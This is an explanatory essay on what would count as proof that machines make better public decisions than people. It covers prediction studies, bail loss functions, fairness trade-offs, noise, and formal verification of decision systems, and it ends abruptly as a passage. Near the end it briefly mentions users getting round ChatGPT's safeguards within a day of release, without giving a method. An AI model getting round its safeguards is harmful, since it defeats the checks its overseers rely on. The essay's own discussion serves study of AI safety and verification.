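# Can a machine be proved to make better public decisions than people, and what would count as proof?

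## What the claim says and what "proof" can mean

Judges, doctors, air traffic controllers and welfare officials make decisions about other people under uncertainty, and people can lose their liberty, health or lives when those decisions are wrong. For about a century, psychologists and statisticians have asked whether a formula or a computer program could make such decisions better. The question has become more urgent as artificial intelligence (AI) has spread. Some American courts give judges computed risk scores for defendants they may release before trial, doctors consult software that estimates a patient's prospects, and driverless cars carry passengers on public roads. Advocates of wider use often argue that the machine already decides better than the people it would assist or replace. To judge that claim, we need to know what "better" means, which people the machine is being compared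 with, and what sort of evidence supports it.

### Where the comparison began

The earliest known comparison concerned parole. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 people released from three state prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many pointed towards success (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). Prison psychiatrists also made their own forecasts.

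Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set this study beside others in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction "clinical" if a trained person weighed the facts informally and "statistical" if it came from a formula or table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's parole figures. Two of the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, against 76 per cent for Burgess's count, but only 30 and 51 per cent of the time when they predicted failure, against 69 per cent for the count. They also left an unknown share of cases undecided, whereas the count covered everyone.

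Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly relevance is defined. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because the original study's statistics were faulty. One study in the book hints that people do worse because they combine their observations poorly. Skilled readers of case interviews could rate particular features of a case reliably enough for a crude index to predict how the client would progress. When the same readers made the prediction themselves from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity.

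In the best-known count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. In an earlier tally of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found that 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies that favoured the clinician had nothing obvious in common.

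Newer medical evidence is less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models*, collected 124 comparisons of how well doctors and statistical models separate patients who will have a given outcome from those who will not. They found no significant difference in 58, an advantage for the models in 31 and an advantage for the doctors in 35. The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration, meaning whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. The reviewers judged 39 of their 41 studies to be at high risk of bias, so the review is a poor basis for a verdict either way, but it is still hard to keep treating the older, nearly unanimous findings as a law.

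### The terms of the comparison

A decision rule is anything that turns the facts of a case into a decision. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts that Abraham Wald, the mathematician who founded statistical decision theory, counted every possible mapping from data to action as a decision rule. A judge's hunch, a points score on a card and a large language model are all decision rules, so we can compare them on the same scale.

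Bail decisions show how the scale works. At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or demands cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) classifies each decision as right or wrong by how the person would behave if released. That behavior is a potential outcome, meaning what would happen in a case under a given decision, even one that nobody took. A decision is wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime or misses a court date (a harmful release), or demands bail from someone who would have done neither if released (needless bail).

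The loss is a number stating how bad each kind of wrong decision is. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a harmful release at 1 and let a second number, written here as ℓ, stand for the loss from needless bail. A rule's expected loss, R, is its average over cases:

R = (share of cases with a harmful release) + ℓ × (share of cases with needless bail)

Suppose that in every 100 cases a judge makes 10 harmful releases and 20 needless bail orders, while a machine would make 6 and 30. If the two errors are equally bad, so that ℓ is 1, the judge's expected loss is 0.30 and the machine's is 0.36. If needless bail is only a quarter as bad, the judge's expected loss is 0.15 and the machine's is 0.135, so the machine does better. The ranking changes even though the error rates stay the same, because it depends on the choice of ℓ, which is a value judgement.

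This measure leaves out what happens after the judge demands bail. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) extends Wald's theory to losses that depend on every potential outcome in a case. Under such a loss, withholding a drug from a patient it would have saved can count as worse than withholding it from one who would have died anyway. This approach requires stronger assumptions, because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same patient.

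Two more terms complete the claim. The human baseline is the group of people with whom one compares the machine: average practitioners, the best of them, or practitioners who have a machine to help them. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and types of case for which the builders designed and tested a system, such as first-arrest hearings in one county or dry city streets below a certain speed. The claim that a machine decides better than people then reads:

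R(machine) < R(human), over a stated operating domain

Anyone who leaves out the loss, the baseline or the domain has not yet said anything that evidence could confirm or refute.

### A model, a set of records, or the world

People assert this inequality about three different things, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

One version of the claim is that the machine makes the best decisions possible within a mathematical model. An analyst models how cases arise and how outcomes depend on the facts, then works out which decision rule has the lowest expected loss. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that no decision-maker can do better on average than a perfectly rational one who knows the model and sees the same information.

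Suppose that, among arrested people who look identical on the recorded facts, 30 in 100 would offend if released. With ℓ at 1, the average loss per case is 0.30 if the whole group is released and 0.70 if the whole group must post bail. If a judge picks half of them for bail on a hunch unrelated to how they would behave, it is 0.50. No rule that uses only the recorded facts can beat releasing everyone in this group, and repeating the calculation for each such group gives the best rule overall. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) applies this argument to Meehl's problem and concludes that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition". The conclusion holds for questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable facts, if everyone agrees to score by averages and the future resembles the past. Those are large premises, and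 if the 30 in 100 became 60 in 100 next year, the recommended rule would be wrong even though the derivation was still valid.

A second version of the claim is that the machine did better on recorded cases. The parole study and the 136 studies in the meta-analysis provide this kind of evidence. Unlike a model, they provide evidence about real people, but that evidence has weaknesses. A formula fitted to one set of cases tends to do worse on new ones. The crude index built from case interviews had a correlation of 0.62 with the outcome in the cases used to construct it, and 0.52 in 47 new ones. Records also contain only the outcomes of decisions people made. Everyone in Burgess's sample had left prison, so the data could not show how the prisoners the board kept inside would have behaved if released. Most of these studies also scored forecasts by accuracy, which treats every error as equally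 bad. When some errors do more harm than others, a more accurate forecast may not lead to a decision with a lower loss.

Officials considering a system need a third version of the claim, that the machine will make better decisions than people once it is in use. For that to be true, future cases must resemble the recorded ones, staff must use the system roughly as its designers intended, and the people it affects must not change their behaviour in ways that make its predictions less accurate. A record of past success can make these conditions more or less plausible, but it cannot prove that they will hold.

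### Better than whom, and in which cases

Expected loss is an average, so a rule can have the lower expected loss and still do worse in many individual cases. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but this week has a broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg will predict better than someone who relies on the 90 per cent figure. Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot such things, but replied that one should then count how often the exceptions they make are right. Recht points out that this reply already assumes a way of judging predictions, which is to count how often they are right.

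Whether a machine or a person makes fewer errors can depend on the mix of cases, as some invented figures show. Suppose a machine errs in 10 per cent of routine cases and 40 per cent of unusual ones, while a person errs in 15 per cent of routine cases and 20 per cent of unusual ones. If 5 cases in 100 are unusual, the machine's overall error rate is 11.5 per cent and the person's is 15.25 per cent. The machine is better on average, but anyone with an unusual case has good reason to want the person to decide it. If more than a fifth of cases are unusual, the person is better on average too. A claim that the machine decides better must therefore specify its operating domain, including the mix of cases.

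A formula can also beat the average practitioner without beating the best one. Meehl reported a study in which 14 college counsellors forecast the grades of 543 first-year students. A formula using a test score and high-school rank was more accurate than 11 of them. The other three did better than the formula, but not by a significant margin. In a smaller study at Harvard, with 100 students and three members of the dean's office, the formula came second. Meehl doubted that the top rank in such studies meant much, since someone in any group of equally mediocre guessers will come first by luck. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to see whether the lead lasts. His doubt is fair, but some practitioners may still be reliably better than the formula. If so, an agency could send them the hard cases.

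Another baseline is a practitioner who uses the machine. Counsellors in the grades study who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was of borderline significance. But the weaker counsellors improved enough to match the stronger ones. So a tool can improve human decisions and still be more accurate when nobody adjusts its output.

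### Three senses of proof

A mathematical proof is deductive, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Another mathematician or a computer program can check every step. Later observations cannot overturn the deduction, but they can show that a premise is false. For decisions about people, the premises include a description of how people behave.

Statistical proof works from a sample and accepts a known risk of error. An upper confidence bound is a limit calculated from the sample by a method that would put the limit at or above the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95 per cent. If the 95 per cent upper bound on R(machine) minus R(human) is below zero, the data favour the machine. If the machine were in fact no better, this method would wrongly favour it at most about one time in twenty.

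The number of cases matters a lot. Suppose the human error rate is 20 per cent and the machine's is 18 per cent, each measured on its own random sample of 1,000 cases. The upper bound on the difference (machine minus human) is then about 0.9 percentage points above zero, so the machine's lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 cases each and the same error rates, the bound is about 1.1 points below zero. But more cases do not always help. In the bail experiment that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, a judge always made the final decision, so there are no outcomes from a machine deciding alone. The data can therefore only place the difference in expected loss for that comparison within a range, and some of that range would remain even with unlimited cases of the same kind.

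Legal proof is evidence strong enough to act on. A court or regulator usually has to decide by a deadline with the evidence available, and refusing to decide leaves the existing practice in place. The law therefore sets out who must produce the evidence and who loses if it falls short (the burden of proof), and how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof), which varies with what is at stake. This legal standard can differ from a statistical one. A regulator may approve a medical device on data that would not satisfy a statistician, or reject one with strong statistical results because its makers tested it on the wrong patients.

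Different kinds of evidence support each of the three claims about machines. A theorem about the best possible decision, or about whether a program meets its specification, supports the claim about a model. Past records and tests on prepared cases support the claim about those cases. Randomised trials and the accident records of systems in use bear on the claim about the world, most directly for the places, people and years they cover.

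## Choosing the measure of a better decision

The choice of loss can reverse a ranking, as in the bail figures above, and it can also break an apparent tie. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 arrested people would reoffend if released. A judge releases 110 of the 200 and detains 160 people who would not have reoffended. A machine working from the same files releases 70 of the 200 but wrongly detains 200 others. Each makes 270 mistakes, so they tie at 73 per cent if we count only correct decisions.

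As before, the loss from a harmful release is 1 and the loss from a wrongful detention is ℓ. The judge's expected loss is then 0.110 + 0.160ℓ, and the machine's is 0.070 + 0.200ℓ. The machine does better only if ℓ is below 1, meaning that a harmful release counts for more than a wrongful detention.

| Loss from a wrongful detention (ℓ) | Judge's expected loss | Machine's expected loss | Better rule |
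|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.470 | Judge |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.270 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.120 | Machine |

People disagree widely about the right value of ℓ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. That puts ℓ below 0.4, where the machine does clearly better than the judge. The English jurist William Blackstone, writing about punishment for past crimes, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied that ratio to bail would set ℓ at 10 and prefer the judge. Neither side has made a mistake of fact. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization* that for most uses of such systems there is no consensus on how to weigh the two errors.

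People do not have to agree fully on ℓ, though. In this example the machine prevents 40 missed reoffences but adds 40 wrongful detentions, so the break-even rate is one for one. If it added only 10 wrongful detentions, it would be better in the view of anyone who thought a missed reoffence more than a quarter as bad as a wrongful detention, which is nearly everyone except those who share Blackstone's view. An analyst can therefore report the break-even rate and let legislators say which side of it they are on.

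### When the weights stop mattering

One rule dominates another if it makes fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. It is then the better rule whatever positive weights we give the two kinds of error. Suppose the machine produces a risk score and the court detains everyone above a cut-off. The court raises the cut-off to detain fewer people, and the machine now wrongly detains 150 and misses 100. Its expected loss is 0.100 + 0.150ℓ, which is lower than the judge's for every positive ℓ, so Blackstone's followers and their opponents should both prefer the machine at this cut-off.

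Changing the cut-off has not made the machine any better at telling people apart. The original cut-off made the comparison seem to depend on personal preference. A more informative test holds one kind of error at the judge's level and compares the other. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023) describes a study of real bail records that makes this kind of argument. He adds that the balance between less crime and less detention remains a political choice.

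Dominance covers only the kinds of error being compared. Suppose 10 of the judge's 110 missed reoffences are violent, against 20 of the machine's 100. The machine still makes fewer errors of both original kinds, but it misses more violent reoffences, so the choice again depends on how the errors are weighted. Each further distinction makes dominance harder to achieve. The most disputed distinction is who the errors affect.

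### Errors that fall unevenly on two groups

COMPAS is a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of the people who received it went on to reoffend. Both descriptions were accurate. Chouldechova, who reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants, showed that when groups reoffend at different rates the two kinds of equality cannot hold together. The quantities obey an identity:

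FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk.

The identity follows from simple counting, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people shows. Let PPV be 0.6 and FNR 0.4 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so there are 500 reoffenders and the rule flags 300 of them. For those 300 to make up 60 per cent of everyone flagged, the rule must also flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.4. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so there are 200 reoffenders and the rule flags 120 of them, along with 80 of the 800 non-reoffenders, a false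 positive rate of 0.1. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both groups and the rule catches the same share of reoffenders in each.

The rule could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.1 and keep PPV at 0.6 only by missing 85 per cent of that group's reoffenders. The gap in reoffending rates was narrower in Broward County, where the recorded rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. At the original illustrative PPV and FNR, those rates give false positive rates of about 0.42 and 0.26.

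Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They asked for calibration within each group, for reoffenders in both groups to have the same average score (call it x), and for non-reoffenders in both groups to have the same average score (call it y). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

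p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1, y is 0 and the division is undefined. Accepting approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

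Their theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of judges. A critic who shows that a machine has unequal false positive rates therefore also needs to measure the judge's rates before having a reason to prefer the judge. If the judge's labels are equally reliable across groups with different base rates, the judge's error rates will also be unequal.

Which rate should be equal depends partly on what the label does to people. Chouldechova's argument concerns uses in which a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, so a false positive harms the person labelled. Perhaps none of these rates can provide the answer. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a system that forecasts where crime will occur with one that detects crimes already committed or under way, and argues that equal predictive value cannot explain the moral difference between them, since both operate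 in the same unjust society.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

A high score can also bring help, in which case scoring someone too low harms them. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one such product gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme.

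The software was fair by one measure, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, for example, they cost $5,147 and $4,995 a year. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The developers had trained the software to predict spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically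 qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the outcome to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The flare-up model did worse on a test that scored models by spending, because its top-scoring patients accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the cost model. A hospital that used this test to find the more accurate model would have chosen the cost model, which served the hospital's purpose less well.

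Doctors made the final enrolment decision for patients the software referred to them, but their choices raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of those who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

Criminal justice has the same problem, but it is harder to correct there because hospitals record illness, while nobody records all crime. In any real dataset, the 200 people who "would reoffend" in the example above are people whom the police would arrest again. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra information can then do harm. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer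 offences to build up a given record there, so this person has probably offended less, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes the district will predict arrest better but may predict crime worse. Whether it does depends on how strongly crime itself varies between districts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to make an assumption about this because it cannot be determined from arrest data, so testing the model against arrest records cannot show whether including the district makes it worse at predicting crime.

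### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues combined these and other complaints into a general argument against what they call predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the health software in Obermeyer's study, and a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

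They raise seven objections, including the use of proxies and unequal error rates between groups. They also argue that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A student may look certain to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that. The decision may also affect the outcome, since high bail can make reoffending more likely. Models also tend to work poorly in places unlike those their data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, was built on 1.5 million cases. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people.

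Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant but predicted hardly better than a formula that used two. Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis, sold it to hundreds of hospitals, and advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so a coin toss scores 0.5. Independent researchers measured 0.63. The remaining objections are that people game the measures and that those affected have no practical way to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for each objection in each of the eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise.

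The objections are sound as warnings, and the proxy argument has strong evidence behind it, but the general conclusion is less secure. Many of the 56 entries in Wang and colleagues' table rest on circumstantial evidence or on studies of similar systems, which they attribute largely to developers' secrecy. More importantly, the table leaves out judges and caseworkers. A judge who sets bail by a private estimate of risk also acts on a prediction without knowing what effect the decision will have. Judges, too, see arrests rather than crimes, and they face the same unpredictable defendants. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. That result counts against COMPAS, but it does not show that intuition predicts well. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) describe the choice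 as one between human algorithms and digital ones, and ask which will work better.

Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They also point out that officials have other options, such as published rules based on simple categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. This is a good reply to anyone who compares a machine only with the current staff, but it does not show that the current staff should keep making the decisions in the meantime.

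### Inconsistency as a kind of error

People are inconsistent in a way that a fixed formula is not. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein distinguish bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads five pounds too heavy, and noisy if it gives a different reading each time you step on it. Paul Rand, who interviewed Sunstein for the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, described a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and all agreed on a prison term in only three.

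People tend to answer hypothetical cases carelessly, so Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett looked for a setting where judges had a reason to concentrate. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) uses an early-career judicial exam in Poland, in which candidates spent 390 minutes on a sentencing task that affected their career prospects. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54 per cent of candidates gave the same offender a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. Exam candidates may disagree more than experienced judges do, but they all read the same file, so differences between cases cannot explain the spread.

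In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 misdemeanour bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under. Some of this inconsistency may reflect good judgement that the data could not capture. The researchers read a sample of hearing records for decisions that no simple model could explain. They traced every one to a form error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

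Noise has a useful property for anyone trying to compare decision-makers, which is that one can measure it without knowing the right answer. If two judges give the same thief four months and a fine, at least one of them has missed whatever the right sentence is. But consistency alone does not make a rule better. For a numerical judgement such as the length of a sentence,

average squared error = bias² + noise²

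where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right sentence is 24 months. Judges who average 24 with a standard deviation of 6 have an average squared error of 36. A formula that hands down 30 months every time also scores 36. If it hands down 34 months it scores 100, and it does so with perfect consistency. Its mistakes also all point the same way, whereas an unlucky defendant before a noisy court might at least draw a milder judge on appeal.

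Some machines are noisy too. Sunstein told Big Brains that algorithms give the same answer every time, which is true of a points card. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, criticises the book for discussing algorithms in less depth than its other subjects. That matters because language models can give different answers to the same question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put the same moral dilemmas to four models repeatedly. The Chinese model DeepSeek gave identical verdicts in 86.6 per cent of scenarios, and the highest rate in the group was 96.1 per cent. Any two models agreed only 63 to 77 per cent of the time, so if a country's courts bought different models, verdicts would still depend partly on which court heard the case.

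Irrelevant changes in wording can also change a model's verdict. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) rewrote inputs in a chatty style without changing their substance. This flipped about 12 per cent of one Llama model's verdicts, compared with about 2 per cent for the most robust model tested. Newer or larger models tended to be steadier. Models can also be inconsistent in the same ways as people. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found that when models and human experts assessed people for disability support, both made decisions that fitted poorly with their own ratings of how well the person could function.

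The noise argument still favours machines, since 96 per cent self-agreement is well above the Harris County magistrates' 76 per cent, although the tasks differ. But courts can also reduce noise with a rulebook. While American federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than their colleagues did. The gap doubled once the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

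### Values that no outcome score contains

Even if a machine dominates the judge, predicts the right outcome and treats groups acceptably, a defendant it detains could object that nobody gave a reason or listened to a correction. Wang and colleagues consider a decision contestable only if the person affected gets an explanation, can see the data and the details of the model, and has an accessible way to have errors reviewed. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to meet that standard, and they add that meeting it would reduce the savings that make automation attractive. In the Netherlands, authorities using an automated system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data. The parents had no effective recourse, and the government eventually resigned.

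Part of the value of an appeal shows up in the outcomes. Appeals catch errors, so a rule with a working appeal system should have a lower expected loss than the same rule without one. Manchanda and colleagues found that judges often behave like simple formulas, but they still oppose replacing judges, partly because mistakes in criminal records are common and someone has to be able to correct them. The rest of an appeal's value does not depend on errors, because most people think that even someone who was correctly detained was owed a reason.

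One way to include the right to an explanation is to add a fixed amount to the loss for every unexplained decision, but a large enough gain in accuracy would then outweigh the right. The alternative is to treat the right as a constraint, by first excluding every rule that does not both give reasons and allow an appeal, then choosing the remaining rule with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that with ℓ at 1 an opaque model has an expected loss of 0.20, a printed points card 0.22 and the judge 0.27. The constraint excludes the model, and the card beats the judge. Requiring reasons has raised the expected loss by 0.02, or 20 more errors in every 1,000 cases, and the public can decide whether to accept that. Sometimes the increase is close to zero, since on a range of tasks formulas simple enough to work out by hand have been about as accurate as machine learning. A stricter constraint, such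 as the right to have a human being decide, excludes both the model and the card. The comparison is then between judges who have the tool and judges who do not.

Such constraints must also apply to people, who do not always meet them. Sunstein describes research in which a defendant's mugshot helped predict whether the judge would order jail, with tidy-looking defendants more likely to go free. No judge would record tidiness as a reason for release, but anyone reading a printed formula could at least see which factors it used.

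Reasons and appeals also vary in quality. A letter may give only a two-digit code as the reason, and an appeal may take longer than the detention it challenges. Someone has to set a minimum standard, which is as much a value judgement as the choice of ℓ. For some decisions, there may be little to check besides reasons and appeals. *Golem.AI* (2025) argues that hiring, sentencing and medical treatment have no independent standard of the right answer, so only public argument and agreement can validate a claim to decide them better. That goes too far for medicine, where patients recover or die, but it is close to the truth for sentencing and for government decisions where people disagree about the aim itself. Even there, an inspector can check whether each prisoner received written reasons and a review within 48 hours, without judging how long the sentence should have been.

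## Formal verification: what can be proved about a decision system

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, given stated assumptions. The proof covers every case the assumptions allow, including cases that have never come up. By contrast, an inspector who reads 500 prison files can report that all 500 prisoners had a review within 48 hours, but can't guarantee that the next prisoner will. Chip designers were using formal verification routinely by 2000, according to *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Public decisions are harder to verify than chips because most of what matters about them happens outside the computer.

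### From a specification to a guarantee

Suppose a court uses a points card to recommend detention or release. The card gives 2 points for a violent charge, 1 for each previous conviction up to 3, 1 for being under 23, and 1 for missing a court date in the past two years. It recommends detention at 4 points or more. The court wants to be sure the card never recommends detention for someone who faces a non-violent charge and has no previous convictions. That requirement is the specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do.

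Such a defendant scores no points for the charge or for convictions. The other two items add at most 1 point each, so the total cannot exceed 2, which is below 4. A computer could also prove this by checking every case, since the card distinguishes only 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 kinds of defendant.

The guarantee applies to the facts entered on the card, whether or not they are true. If a clerk copies a stranger's three convictions onto the record of a 20-year-old first offender, the card recommends detention and the proof is still valid. A guarantee about what happens to people needs a world model, a formal description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. For example, the specification might be that nobody waits more than 48 hours for a hearing. In the model, the clerk logs every arrest within 12 hours and the court hears every logged case within another 30, so the longest possible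 wait is 42 hours and the specification is met. If the court closes for a three-day holiday and somebody waits four days, the deduction is still valid, but the model's assumption about the court was false.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by scientists from 11 countries, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as making sure that the specification and the system meet people's needs. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have passed verification while failing validation. A sound proof that its code correctly computed predicted spending would not have stopped sicker Black patients from losing places to healthier white ones.

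### Why nobody has to trust the author

A formal proof is a list of lines, each either an assumption or derived from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that checks each line and rejects the proof if any line fails. Checking requires no knowledge of the subject, so the program can be very small. The checker for Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People therefore need to understand the checker but not the proof, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

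Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each line offered two choices, a 40-line proof would be one of about a trillion candidates. Splitting the task into two 20-line proofs would cut the search to about two million. AI systems have become good at this kind of search, and their wrong guesses do no harm because the checker rejects them.

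Who or what wrote a proof therefore matters little. If an AI company publishes its model's proof of a famous conjecture along with a formal version, a reader who distrusts both the company and the model can run a checker on the formal version.

Someone given a machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture still has to confirm that the formal statement is that conjecture and not an easier one that resembles it. This is manageable because mathematicians agree on the definitions. A court given a checked proof that a program "makes better bail decisions" would first have to ask how "better" was formally defined, and might never get past that question.

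The same method works for software. In 1998 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it will obey the recipient's rules. The recipient checks the proof before running the program. An agency that bought software this way would not need to take the vendor's word for any property in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and they want people to stay in charge of the specification. The computer also has to behave as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

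### Benefit rules as programs

Benefit calculations suit formal methods better than bail decisions do, because the law fixes the right answer. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Statutes typically state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. French family benefits, for instance, start with the second child, but in some overseas territories they start with the first. Catala lets a programmer mark a rule as an exception and write it next to the article it comes from, so that a lawyer can check the code against the text one paragraph at a time. If two exceptions apply to the same family and nothing settles which one wins, the program reports a conflict, whereas ordinary code might pick one without warning.

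Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core steps that turn a Catala text into a running program preserve its meaning. When they formalised the French family benefit rules, they found an error in the official implementation. Ordinary testing might have found it too. Formalising a statute is also useful because somebody has to settle every case the wording leaves open, and a lawyer can then see how they settled it.

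A proof about the translation cannot show that the lawyer read the statute correctly, which is a matter for the courts. It also does not protect against bad data. The Dutch authorities often accused parents of welfare fraud based on incorrect records, and a verified calculation would have produced the same accusations from those records.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the world. They object to relying on tests alone. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. They also cite bridge engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade once engineers had a better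 theory of structures.

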